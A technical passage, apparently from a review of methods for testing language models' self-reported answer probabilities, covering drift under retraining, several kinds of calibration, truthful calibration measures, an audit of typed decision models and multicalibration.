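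A developer could apply the same idea to self-reports by using the adapter only for reports and answering object questions with the original weights. The recorded answers would then remain an accurate target, because training the adapter would not change the model's answers. However, the reports might rest on clues about the question instead of on the model's own computation. If so, later training that changed the answers could make the reports wrong without warning.

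### Repeated measuring and retraining

If one model must both answer questions and predict its own answers, the developer can retrain it on newly measured answers. In Blandfort and Pawar's version, each round fine-tunes the original model on labels taken from the latest model's behaviour. The process reaches a fixed point when the resulting model's behaviour matches the labels it was trained on. They ran only one round.

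A second round of training would show how much the drift depends on the labels, which one round cannot show. Suppose changing the labels by some amount changes the trained model's behaviour by at most L times that amount. The change in behaviour from the first round to the second is then at most L times the original drift. For Llama, whose initial drift was 0.269, that change would be at most 0.135 if L were 0.5, and the change in the following round would be at most 0.067. If training on any numbers causes the same drift, L is zero, and labels from the first trained model are already correct for the second. If L is 1 or more, the model's behaviour may never converge.

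Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, used reinforcement learning to train models on several kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as how often their code would call a built-in function. For such rates, the score was one minus the squared difference between the stated and measured rates, which is a proper score. The labels normally came from the model's behaviour before training. Periodically replacing them with labels from the current model made no significant difference, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the small size of their LoRA updates. The result would also fit a model that reports its current behaviour even when trained on old labels.

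Their evaluation controls well for models becoming easier to predict. It measures behaviour on the trained model itself and subtracts the score of a simple predictor that uses only the model's overall tendencies. A model that collapsed to one behaviour would have no advantage over the simple predictor, which would also be right. Training on a mixture of tasks still increased this advantage for all three models tested, though Qwen3-8B's average rose only from 0.108 to 0.120. Models trained to predict their own behaviour did not consistently beat other models trained to predict the same behaviour.

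### Training the answers to match a stated distribution

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have trained a model to state its full answer distribution and then measured its answers again. The closest work does the reverse, training models to give answers that fit a distribution stated in the prompt. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) did this with supervised fine-tuning on 12 models. The improvement carried over to kinds of distribution not used in training, but some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic.

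Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model gives a group of answers, and an answer x earns

2·(q(x) − f(x)),

where q(x) is its target probability and f(x) is its frequency among the other answers in the group. Answers that are too rare earn a positive reward and those that are too common a negative one. On average, this reward moves the model directly towards a lower quadratic divergence from the target. Subtracting the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, adds a slight push towards fewer answers. With 64 answers per group and a model free to choose any distribution, this shifts at most 1.6 percentage points of probability.

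When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, a small Qwen model answered "heads" with probability 67.8% before training and 4.1% after, which is still about eight times the correct rate.

This reward could also keep a model's answers from drifting while a separate reward trains its self-reports. If q were the answer distribution recorded before training, the reward would pull the answers back to their original frequencies. Nobody has yet shown that the two rewards work together.

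### What a sound test would measure

Testing trained self-reports requires sampling repeated answers to each object question before and after training, with the same sampling settings and on questions not used for training. Drift can then be separated from collapse by measuring how often two old answers match, how often two new answers match, and how often an old answer matches a new one. In the example where the answer probabilities drift from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), these rates are 0.38, 0.445 and 0.405. The drift, measured as a quadratic divergence, is 0.38 + 0.445 − 2 × 0.405 = 0.015. The rise from 0.38 to 0.445 shows that the answers have become more concentrated, as does the fall in the effective number of answers, calculated from entropy, from 2.8 to about 2.6.

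A low rate of agreement between old and new answers doesn't by itself show drift. Here they agree 40.5% of the time, but two answers from the unchanged model would agree only 38% of the time. With 50 answers before training and 50 after, the drift estimate for one question has a standard deviation of about 0.039, too large to detect a drift of 0.015. Averaging over 100 similar questions reduces the standard deviation to about 0.004.

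The evaluator should then compute the divergence of each trained report from both the old and the new answers. A report that has changed along with the answers will be closer to the new ones. If the answers have barely changed, the comparison is not very informative, so it helps to include a model whose answers the researchers have deliberately changed through other training.

Interpreting the results requires control models. A copy trained on the same prompts, but with the recorded distributions shuffled among questions, would show how much of the drift comes simply from fine-tuning on numbers. A different model, trained on the trained model's new answers, would show how well another model could predict them. If it predicted them as well as the trained model did, the trained model's reports might still be accurate, but their accuracy would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

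## Kinds of calibration, and what top-label calibration misses

Researchers can check a report about one question against repeated answers to that question. Most research on stated probabilities instead tests calibration, which pools many questions. Events that a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time. A report over several answers contains several probabilities, so researchers can apply this test in several ways, and a report that passes one version can be badly wrong under another.

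### Four versions of the condition

Suppose an evaluator picks a question at random from a collection, receives the report p and observes one answer i. For a self-report, i is an answer the model gives to the object question. For correctness confidence, i is the correct answer. The definitions are the same in both cases. The highest stated probability is max p, and the answer that has it is top(p).

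*Confidence calibration* uses only the top probability and pools all answers:

P(i = top(p) | max p = c) = c for every c.

Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object that a forecaster always names the top answer along with its probability, so the condition should hold for each named answer separately. They call this *top-label calibration*:

P(i = a | top(p) = a, max p = c) = c for every answer a and every c.

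*Class-wise calibration*, which Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, distinguish from confidence calibration, uses every probability in the report, one answer at a time:

P(i = j | p(j) = c) = c for every answer j and every c.

*Canonical calibration* uses the whole report at once:

P(i = j | p) = p(j) for every report p and every answer j.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to answers A, B and C on many questions, canonical calibration requires A to be correct on 50% of those questions, B on 30% and C on 20%.

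Names vary between papers, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses "distribution calibration" for canonical calibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) uses "top-label calibration" for what Gupta and Ramdas call confidence calibration.

Canonical calibration implies the other three, because they only average over larger groups of reports. Top-label calibration implies confidence calibration for the same reason. Class-wise calibration implies top-label calibration at probabilities above 0.5, since an answer with more than half the probability is always the top one. At lower probabilities it does not guarantee top-label calibration, as an example with three equally common reports shows.

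| Report | Frequencies of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) |

Two reports give A a probability of 40%. A occurs 50% of the time after one and 30% after the other, which averages to 40%. The errors on B and C cancel in the same way, so class-wise calibration holds. But top-label calibration fails, because only the report in the top row has a top probability of 40%, and its top answer occurs 50% of the time.

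*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of six reports that satisfy all three weaker conditions but not the canonical one. After the report (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the frequencies are (0.7, 0, 0.3), so the second answer never occurs despite its stated probability of 10%. After the report (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), the same answer occurs 20% of the time, so the two errors cancel.

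When there are only two possible answers, top-label, class-wise and canonical calibration are equivalent. Vaicenavicius and colleagues mistakenly include confidence calibration in this equivalence, even though confidence calibration still pools reports that favour "yes" with reports that favour "no".

### Right about the top answer, wrong about the rest

Suppose a model always reports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for answers A, B and C, but gives those answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top answer comes up exactly as often as it states, so its confidence calibration and top-label calibration are both perfect. But its stated probabilities for B and C are swapped, and no amount of data on the top answer would reveal this. The total variation error, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is on the wrong answer. The quadratic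 divergence is 0.08 and the logarithmic divergence is 0.22 nats.

Even when the top probability c is correct, the total variation error of the whole distribution can be as high as 1 − c. For example, if a model answers with probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.4) but reports (0.6, 0.4, 0), the error is 0.4. Top-label calibration therefore guarantees a small error only when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

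Even when the top answer's probability is well calibrated, how the remaining probability is divided may matter. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a vehicle's camera system that reports "no creature 90%, person 10%, animal 0%" or "no creature 90%, person 0%, animal 10%". Any test that considers only the top answer treats the two reports as the same, though a driver might act differently on each.

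A rare harmful answer is even easier to miss. Suppose that a model asked for a password refuses 95% of the time, evades the question 4% of the time and reveals the password 1% of the time, but states probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0%. Top-label calibration holds, because the 95% is correct. Class-wise calibration fails, because the model sometimes reveals the password despite stating a probability of zero, but the usual summary of class-wise error averages the gaps over all the answers. Here the gaps are 0, 1 and 1 percentage points, which average 0.67. With 100 possible answers and no other gaps, the average would be 0.02. If the model has this 1% chance of revealing the password on only one prompt in a hundred, and none on the rest, but states the same probabilities on all of them, the gap for revealing it shrinks to 0.01 points before any averaging over answers.

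### Opposite errors that cancel

Gupta and Ramdas describe a patient who is told, with 60% confidence, that they have a certain disease. Under confidence calibration, 60% of all patients who received that number have whichever disease the model named for them. The patient wants to know how often the model is right when it gives their particular diagnosis. Suppose it is right 20% of the time for one disease and 100% of the time for another, and it gives the two diagnoses equally often. The average is 60%, so the confidence error is zero, but the top-label error is 40 percentage points.

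The same can happen with self-reports. Suppose a model reports "yes 60%" on half of its questions and answers yes to 20% of them, and reports "no 60%" on the other half and always answers no. Confidence calibration holds, although every report is off by 40 percentage points.

Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in a real image classifier, a ResNet-50 tested on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. Among images classified with 50% to 60% confidence, average confidence nearly matched accuracy, but accuracy was about 20% when the network predicted one category and about 90% when it predicted another. Across four networks, top-label error was often two or three times the confidence error.

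They also found that correcting each category's probability separately reduced the ResNet-50's class-wise error from 0.46 to 0.28 percentage points. Rescaling the corrected probabilities to sum to one, as most earlier work had done, raised the error to 0.50. An evaluator who corrects self-reported probabilities one answer at a time should therefore test calibration again after rescaling.

### Calibration for the people who use the report

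Zhao and colleagues start from what someone will do with a report. A user chooses an action by a rule δ, which depends on the report, and then loses ℓ(i, δ(p)) when answer i occurs. *Decision calibration* requires the loss that the user would calculate from the report to equal the actual loss on average:

E[Σⱼ p(j)·ℓ(j, δ(p))] = E[ℓ(i, δ(p))],

for every loss function in a chosen set and every rule that is optimal for some loss function in that set. Users can then predict their losses, and none of them would do better by following a rule meant for a different user in the set.

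The model with B and C reversed fails this test. Suppose answer C costs an operator 1 unless the operator pays 0.2 to guard against it. Based on the model's reported probabilities, going without the guard should cost 0.1 on average, so the operator doesn't pay for it. The actual average cost is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 the guard would have cost.

Zhao and colleagues prove that several older conditions are decision calibration for particular users. Confidence calibration is decision calibration for people who either name an answer, losing 1 if it is wrong, or abstain and take a fixed loss. Class-wise calibration is the equivalent for people who care about a single answer and can also abstain, and canonical calibration is the equivalent for everyone.

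Most users choose among a few actions, so Zhao and colleagues limit the number of actions to K. A user with two actions divides the space of possible reports with a straight cut, and the condition requires the average report on each side of every such cut to match the frequencies of the answers on that side. If the match must be exact, this condition is no weaker than canonical calibration. When there are finitely many different reports, a straight cut can separate an outermost report from all the others, so that report must be calibrated by itself. The same argument then applies to each remaining report in turn, working inward. The condition becomes weaker when it allows a small error on each cut, because small discrepancies scattered over many reports can cancel on both sides of every cut.

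With that tolerance, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially in the number of actions and answers. The correction procedure repeatedly finds the division of reports with the largest mismatch and shifts the reports to remove it. On ImageNet, it reduced the gap between predicted and actual losses even with 1,000 categories, though the benefit was smaller and overfitting more common than with fewer categories. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) shows that, under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can check and repair decision calibration, even for two actions.

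*U-calibration*, from Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, asks whether the reports are worth using at all. It compares them with a constant report β, the overall frequencies of the answers, under every proper penalty ℓ with values between −1 and 1:

U-calibration error = max over ℓ of Σₜ [ℓ(pₜ, iₜ) − ℓ(β, iₜ)].

If this total grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, anyone who acts on the forecasts does about as well, on average, as they would by always acting on the overall frequencies. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the converse also holds. For yes-or-no forecasts, low calibration error implies low U-calibration error, but not vice versa. A forecaster who states 90% before events that always happen and 10% before events that never happen is miscalibrated by 10 points, yet does at least as well as the constant forecast under every proper penalty. With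 more than two answers, calibrating each answer separately does not guarantee low U-calibration error.

The table shows which conditions each example satisfies. "Opposite errors" refers to the reports of "yes 60%" and "no 60%", and the last column is for a model that reports the overall frequencies on every question.

| Condition | B and C reversed | Opposite errors | Overall frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
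| Confidence | holds | holds | holds |
| Top-label | holds | fails | holds |
| Class-wise | fails | fails | holds |
| Canonical | fails | fails | holds |
| Decision, two actions | fails | fails | holds |
| U-calibration | fails | fails | holds |

### Why even canonical calibration is weak

Suppose a model always answers A to 50 of 100 questions, B to another 30 and C to the remaining 20. If it reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) on every question, it satisfies canonical calibration, because the answers occur with exactly those frequencies among all the questions with that report. But the report is wrong for every individual question, since the model always gives the same answer to it, and the average total variation error is 0.62.

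Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that if you sort questions into groups by any rule and report, for each question, the overall frequencies in its group, the reports are canonically calibrated. They are exactly right if every question is its own group, but carry no information about individual questions if all the questions form one group. Calibrated reports can therefore fail to show which prompts carry a rare risk. If one prompt in a hundred makes a model leak a password 5% of the time and the others never do, reporting a 0.05% chance of a leak on every prompt is perfectly calibrated.

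A proper score penalises this. Let r be the frequencies of the answers among all questions that received the same report p. With the functions G and d from the section on proper scoring rules, averaging over questions gives

average score = average G(r) − average d(p, r).

The last term is the calibration loss, the divergence between the reports and the frequencies that follow them. G(r) measures *refinement*, the score we would get by replacing each report with the frequencies that follow it. Reports that separate questions with different answers have higher refinement.

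A weather forecaster's record allows no further split. For a model's own answers, an evaluator can also measure q, the answer distribution for each question, and the refinement term then divides as well:

average G(r) = average G(q) − average d(r, q).

The loss d(r, q) comes from giving the same report to questions with different answer distributions. The sum of d(p, r) and d(r, q) is d(p, q), the average divergence between each report and the answer distribution for its own question. The table uses the quadratic rule for the 100 questions above.

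| Report | Refinement | Calibration loss | Average score | Average divergence from each question's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies every time | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 80% on the answer the model gives, 10% on each other | 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 100% on the answer the model gives | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Judged by calibration alone, the uninformative report beats the one that identifies the model's answer every time and is merely too cautious.

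### Accuracy on each question

When an evaluator can repeat a question, it is natural to require the reported probabilities to match the answer distribution for that question. A model that meets this requirement on every question satisfies every kind of calibration above, but a model can have perfect canonical calibration and still fail the requirement on every question.

The stronger requirement is also easier to test. Two answers per question give an unbiased estimate of the quadratic divergence, with no need to group similar reports and no limit on the number of possible answers. The estimate is noisy for a single question, but its average over 1,000 questions like the running example has a standard deviation of about 0.015.

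Canonical calibration is hard to test because the evaluator needs several answers that follow the same report, and reports with many entries rarely repeat exactly. Gopalan and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this difficulty. They compare a perfectly calibrated forecaster with one for which any given report is always followed by the same answer, and they vary the reports so much that repeats almost never happen. The two forecasters' records look alike until a report repeats. With self-reports, the evaluator can get a repeat immediately by asking the object question twice. The calibrated model will sometimes give a different answer the second time, which the other model never does.

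Calibration is still needed for correctness confidence, because a factual question has one right answer however often someone asks it. It is also needed when the evaluator cannot repeat the event. For example, a provider may have withdrawn the model and left a log with one answer per question, or an agent's task may change the system it works on. Long tasks may be repeatable but too expensive to run 50 times.

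Calibration can also show what kind of error a model makes. If reports of 80% are followed by the predicted answer only 65% of the time across many questions, a single correction such as temperature scaling may help. A list of errors on individual questions would not show this pattern as clearly. Someone who sees only the report, without the question or the model, can interpret "80%" only by how other reports of 80% turned out. For these purposes calibration supplements the test on each question, which should come first where it is possible.

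### Bins and the bias they cause

The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts reports into bins by their top probability. It then averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

Σ_b (n_b/n)·|frequency in bin b − average stated probability in bin b|.

This estimate can be too high when bins contain few questions, because chance produces gaps even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. It can be too low when bins are wide, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose half the reports in a 60–70% bin are 62% and half are 68%. If the answer is correct 52% of the time in the first group and 78% in the second, the measured error is zero, although the real error is 10 points. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that with fixed bins and unlimited data, the estimate never exceeds the true error and is often below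 it.

Because the bias differs between models, they advise against ranking models by measured calibration error. An evaluator can instead test whether a model's measured error is larger than chance would produce. The test generates artificial answers from the model's stated probabilities, as if those were exactly right, then recomputes the error, and repeats this many times. If the real error is larger than nearly all the artificial ones, the model is miscalibrated. When they applied this test during the training of a small digit classifier, it quite consistently flagged the versions with the best logarithmic scores as miscalibrated.

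The number of bins needed for whole reports grows quickly with the number of answers. With probabilities in steps of 10%, there are 66 possible reports over three answers, 1,001 over five and 92,378 over ten. Gupta and Ramdas consider canonical calibration infeasible to verify with even four or five answers. Gopalan and colleagues prove that any method needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of answers, even just to distinguish perfect calibration from a large error.

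### Kernel tests and cheaper conditions

Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, avoid bins by comparing pairs of questions. Write eᵢ for the distribution that gives the observed answer i probability 1, so that eᵢ − p is the error of one report on one answer. For two independent questions, the squared kernel error in its simplest form is

E[k(p, p′)·(eᵢ − p)·(eᵢ′ − p′)],

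where the kernel k(p, p′) is a weight that is large when the two reports are similar. If the reports are calibrated, the errors have no consistent direction and the average is zero. If similar reports tend to be wrong in the same direction, it is positive. Averaging over all distinct pairs gives an unbiased estimate, from which Widmann and colleagues derive tests with known error rates. *Calibration tests beyond classification* (2022) simplifies the formulation, extends it to any probabilistic prediction and adds faster estimators.

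For the model that always reports (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), k can be 1 for every pair because the reports are identical. The expected value is then 0.08, the quadratic divergence. The product of the two errors is the same expression as the two-answer estimate of the divergence. If only pairs of answers to the same question are given weight, the kernel test becomes a test of accuracy on each question.

The exponential lower bound also applies to kernel tests. When reports over many answers are all far apart, the kernel gives nearly every pair of reports a weight close to zero, so the test has little power to detect calibration errors.

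Other researchers weaken the condition. Class-wise calibration is easy to test, but Gopalan and colleagues show that it no longer holds when a user adds probabilities. In this constructed example, three reports, each giving probabilities for four labels, are equally common.

| Report (cat, dog, car, tree) | Frequencies | Stated "cat or dog" | Actual "cat or dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
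| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.1, 0, 0.4) | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Each label is perfectly calibrated by itself, yet "cat or dog" occurs 60% of the time whether the reported probabilities for the two labels add up to 40% or 70%. Anyone who adds up a model's stated probabilities for several harmful answers would have the same problem.

To prevent it, Gopalan and colleagues propose *projected smooth calibration*. For every subset of the answers, the summed probabilities must be close to those of some perfectly calibrated yes-or-no forecast. The condition is smooth in that small changes to the reported probabilities change the measured error only slightly, unlike with sharp-edged bins. For k answers and a permitted error of α, checking it takes time and data of order k^(O(1/α)). This is polynomial in k for a fixed α but grows quickly as α shrinks,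 and they give evidence that no algorithm can be polynomial in both k and 1/α.

More recent proposals also accept weaker forms of calibration to reduce the data or computation needed. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under $\ell_p$ Error* (2025) defines a range of calibration error measures between one that needs exponentially many samples and one that needs polynomially many. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) measures calibration for a given user's utility function, which remains practical with thousands of possible answers.

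### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Using most measures of calibration error as a training reward would train a model to misreport its probabilities, even if it had exact access to its answer distribution.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give a simple case in which an honest forecaster has a higher measured calibration error than one who always states 50%. The true probabilities of "yes" on different questions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. The honest forecaster states a different number each time, so without bins each number is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the measured error averages about 0.48. The forecaster who always states 50% pools all the questions, and with 1,000 of them the measured error is about 0.013. Bins reduce the gap but don't remove it. Hartline and colleagues also prove that, for all the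 calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every report with the average report never increases the error, whatever the outcomes.

Forecasters who see each outcome before making the next forecast can also hide earlier bad luck. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a fair coin toss, an impossible event and a certain event repeat in that order. An honest forecaster states 50%, 0% and 100%. By chance, the tosses will not come up heads exactly half the time, so the measured error is above zero. A dishonest forecaster also states 50% for the impossible event after heads, or for the certain event after tails. Exactly half of the events with a 50% forecast then happen, and the measured error is zero.

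Proper scores never reward misreporting, but an honest forecaster's average penalty does not shrink to zero with more data, so these scores do not measure calibration by themselves. As a compromise for forecasts made in sequence, Haghtalab and colleagues compute a smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts. The forecaster then does not know which past errors to offset, and honesty is optimal up to a constant factor.

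When all the reports come before any outcome, exact truthfulness is possible. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the method of Hartline and colleagues to reports over several answers. For n questions sorted into bins, they use

(1/n²)·Σ over bins ‖Σ over questions in the bin (p − eᵢ)‖².

The expected value replaces eᵢ with the true distribution q in the same expression and adds (1/n²)·Σ (1 − Σⱼ q(j)²). The added term is the same for every report, so no misreport can lower the expected error. Ordinary squared calibration error also divides each bin's contribution by the number of questions in it, so chance errors add less per question in large bins, which rewards a forecaster for pooling questions. The truthful measure equals the average Brier penalty divided by n when each bin contains one question, and compares only the average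 report with the average outcome when one bin contains all the questions.

For yes-or-no forecasts, Hartline and colleagues average the measure over every cut-off for splitting the reports into two bins. With 1,000 questions and true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected error is about 0.000241 for honest reports and 0.000250 for always stating 50%, so forecasters now have an incentive to report honestly, but a weak one.

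Confidence calibration needs an extra correction because the forecaster chooses which answer counts as the top one. Suppose the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over answers A, B and C, and the bin contains only that question. An honest report makes A the top answer, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A report of (0.33, 0.33, 0.34) makes C the top answer and lowers the error to 0.18, because C is rarer and so whether it occurs is easier to predict. Lu and colleagues remove this incentive to misreport by adding a small penalty whenever the top answer does not occur.

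They also found that a truthful measure ranks models more consistently. When they compared versions of an image classifier from different stages of training, the standard confidence error could rank better predictors as worse calibrated, depending on the number of bins. The truthful errors gave the same ranking regardless of the number of bins. This guarantee holds only for nearly calibrated models, and Lu and colleagues warn that post-trained language models may not meet that condition.

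Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no sequential measure can be exactly truthful and still distinguish calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose that n fair coin tosses precede n events that are certain to happen, and that every toss comes up tails. An honest forecaster has then made n forecasts of 50% for heads and seen no heads, which looks badly miscalibrated. If the forecaster also states 50% for the certain events, the record looks perfect, because half of the 2n events happened. Such a run of tails has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the gain from dishonesty can be extremely small, and Gokul and colleagues construct measures under which it is. U-calibration error is not truthful either, because it rewards forecasters for hedging against future uncertainty, rather than for covering up past errors, according to Qiao and Zhao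 (2025) in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*.

Asking for each self-report in a fresh conversation stops a model from using later reports to cover up past errors, because it never sees the earlier outcomes. Training can still teach the model to pool, which means giving similar reports on all questions. A strictly proper score is therefore a better training reward than a calibration measure, which is more useful for diagnosis after training.

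### An audit of typed decision models

*Typed decision models* became available in 2026. Software sends the model a text, a question and a list of options, and the model returns only a probability distribution over the options, in a single pass. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) audited two of these models: Laya, which has open weights, and Jev, which is available only through an online interface. The main test used 2,000 requests in English and 2,000 in Portuguese, each with five possible descriptions of what the user wanted. The audit compared the models' probabilities with the labelled right answers, so it concerns correctness confidence.

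The formal condition in the audit is confidence calibration, though Brom and Weigang call it top-label calibration. A model that swapped the probabilities of its second- and third-ranked options would still meet this condition. The audit also reports Brier and logarithmic scores, which would reflect the error.

The word "confidence" has several meanings in these products. Laya returns the top probability and a separate number based on entropy, while Jev rescales the top probability so that an even split counts as zero. For the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the top probability is 0.50, Laya's entropy-based number is 0.06 and Jev's rescaled number is 0.25. Only the top probability is meant to match how often the answers are right.

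Jev also rounds to two decimals, and in about three quarters of its answers it assigns one option a probability of exactly 1.00. Temperature scaling cannot correct these probabilities, since it leaves zeros unchanged. Brom and Weigang review earlier evaluations of Jev that had conflicting results. Deußer and colleagues (2026) found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, while Sharma and colleagues (2026) found it systematically underconfident on a synthetic benchmark.

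A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 80% to 96% of the time, with ties counted as half. The audit focuses mainly on software that acts alone above some confidence threshold and passes the other cases to a person, with a promise that a given share of the automatic decisions, such as 95%, will be right. The obvious method is to take the lowest threshold that reached 95% on a test sample. Because this favours thresholds that did well in the sample by chance, the true accuracy is often slightly below the target. The method failed to deliver the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

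A statistical procedure called Learn then Test met the target in all 190. It starts from the highest threshold and moves down only while the sample gives strong evidence that the target is met. Under a similar rule that Brom and Weigang also tested, a threshold needs at least 58 accepted answers with no errors to support a target of 95%, and 298 to support 99%.

These guarantees cover only data like the sample. On newly collected requests, the cautious rules met the guarantee in four of six cases. Ordinary typing errors were enough to break a guarantee based on clean text. When Brom and Weigang set Jev's threshold on English requests and applied it to 51 other language and country settings, the 95% guarantee held in only 8.

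## Whether multicalibration guarantees apply to self-reports

Calibration over a set of questions can hide errors that cancel between subjects. Suppose a model states a 70% probability that it will answer yes to each yes-or-no question, then answers yes to 60% of medical questions and 80% of coding questions. If the two subjects are equally common, the reports are calibrated overall, but they are 10 points too high for medical questions and 10 points too low for coding questions.

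*Multicalibration* requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a safeguard against discrimination. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, which might be right on average but still harm the members who were likely to repay. The paper gives an algorithm for correcting predictions and proves that the corrected predictions are multicalibrated. Whether the proof covers a model's self-reports depends on which numbers the developer corrects and on whether the model's answers stay the same afterwards.

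### Calibration within every group

Let q(x) be the probability of "yes" on question x, and p(x) the predicted probability. Predictions are multicalibrated with tolerance α if, for every group S in the collection and every predicted value v,

|E[q(x) − v | x is in S and p(x) = v]| ≤ α.

The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group, because some values may be too rare to check. Groups can overlap, so one question can belong to the medical, long and Portuguese groups at once. The collection of groups can be very large and can include, for example, every group that a small decision tree can pick out. A larger collection makes the condition stronger. If every question counted as a group, each prediction would have to be within α of the truth.

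Hébert-Johnson and colleagues define multicalibration only for yes-or-no outcomes. For a report over several answers, a developer can require any of the kinds of calibration in the previous section to hold within each group. The strongest version applies canonical calibration:

P(i = j | report p, x is in S) ≈ p(j) for every answer j, report p and group S.

This version needs far more data than the others. With five answers, probabilities in steps of 10% and 20 groups, there are 20,020 combinations of group and report to check. Checking one answer at a time reduces that to 1,100.

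### The correction algorithm step by step

Suppose that 40% of the questions are only medical, 40% are only about coding, and 20% are about medical software and belong to both groups. The model reports "yes 70%" for every question. It answers yes to 55% of the purely medical questions, 85% of the pure coding questions and 70% of those on medical software. Its reports are then 10 points too high across the medical group, 10 points too low across the coding group and right overall.

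The algorithm sorts the questions into cells, one for each combination of group and predicted value. In each cell it compares the average prediction with the observed frequency of "yes". If the gap exceeds the tolerance, it shifts every prediction in the cell by the size of the gap. The shifted predictions belong to different cells, so it sorts the questions again and repeats until every gap is within the tolerance. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that always corrects the cell with the largest squared gap multiplied by its share of the questions.

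| Step | Medical only | Medical software | Coding only | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.018 |
| Lower medical reports of 0.70 by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.012 |
| Raise coding reports of 0.70 by 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.003 |
| Raise coding reports of 0.60 by 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| Lower medical reports of 0.60 by 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0 |

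The first shift makes the reports on medical software worse, and a later shift corrects them. The algorithm has to keep revisiting groups because they overlap.

The correction procedure always stops, because each shift lowers the mean squared error by the cell's share of the questions times the squared gap. The first shift, for example, lowers it by 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006. The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. With a tolerance of 0.1, steps of 0.1 and no group smaller than a tenth of the questions, the proof's upper limit is 1.6 million. Since every shift lowers the error, correction does little harm to accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have a squared error less than 6α above the original's.

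With several answers, the shift is a list of average errors, one per answer. These errors sum to zero, so the corrected probabilities still sum to one. Some may fall below zero, and the developer would then have to clip them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Multicalibration guarantees hold only if the questions and answers come from the same distribution when the developer collects the data and when people use the corrected probabilities. Detommaso and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not hold for prompts written by an adversary. For self-reports, the model and its sampling settings must also stay the same.

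Multicalibration guarantees cover only groups that the developer has specified and that software can recognise in new questions. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that someone can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the cases it gets wrong. For self-reports, the equivalent would be the group of questions on which the model's stated probability is too high.

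The guarantee also requires enough data. In the proof by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the number of samples grows as log|C|/(α^5.5·γ^1.5), where |C| is the number of groups, α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the questions. Doubling the number of groups therefore adds little, but halving the tolerance multiplies the requirement by about 45. The requirement is high partly because each shift creates new cells, so the algorithm chooses what to measure next after seeing the data. A simple average over the same data may then be misleading. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add controlled noise to the measurements to prevent this.

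For self-reports, a developer can sample as many answers as needed, but the software that sorts them makes some mistakes. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) studies correction with several kinds of imperfect labels. In its test on artificial data with a known pattern of label errors, the estimation error shrank in proportion to 1/√n for n samples.

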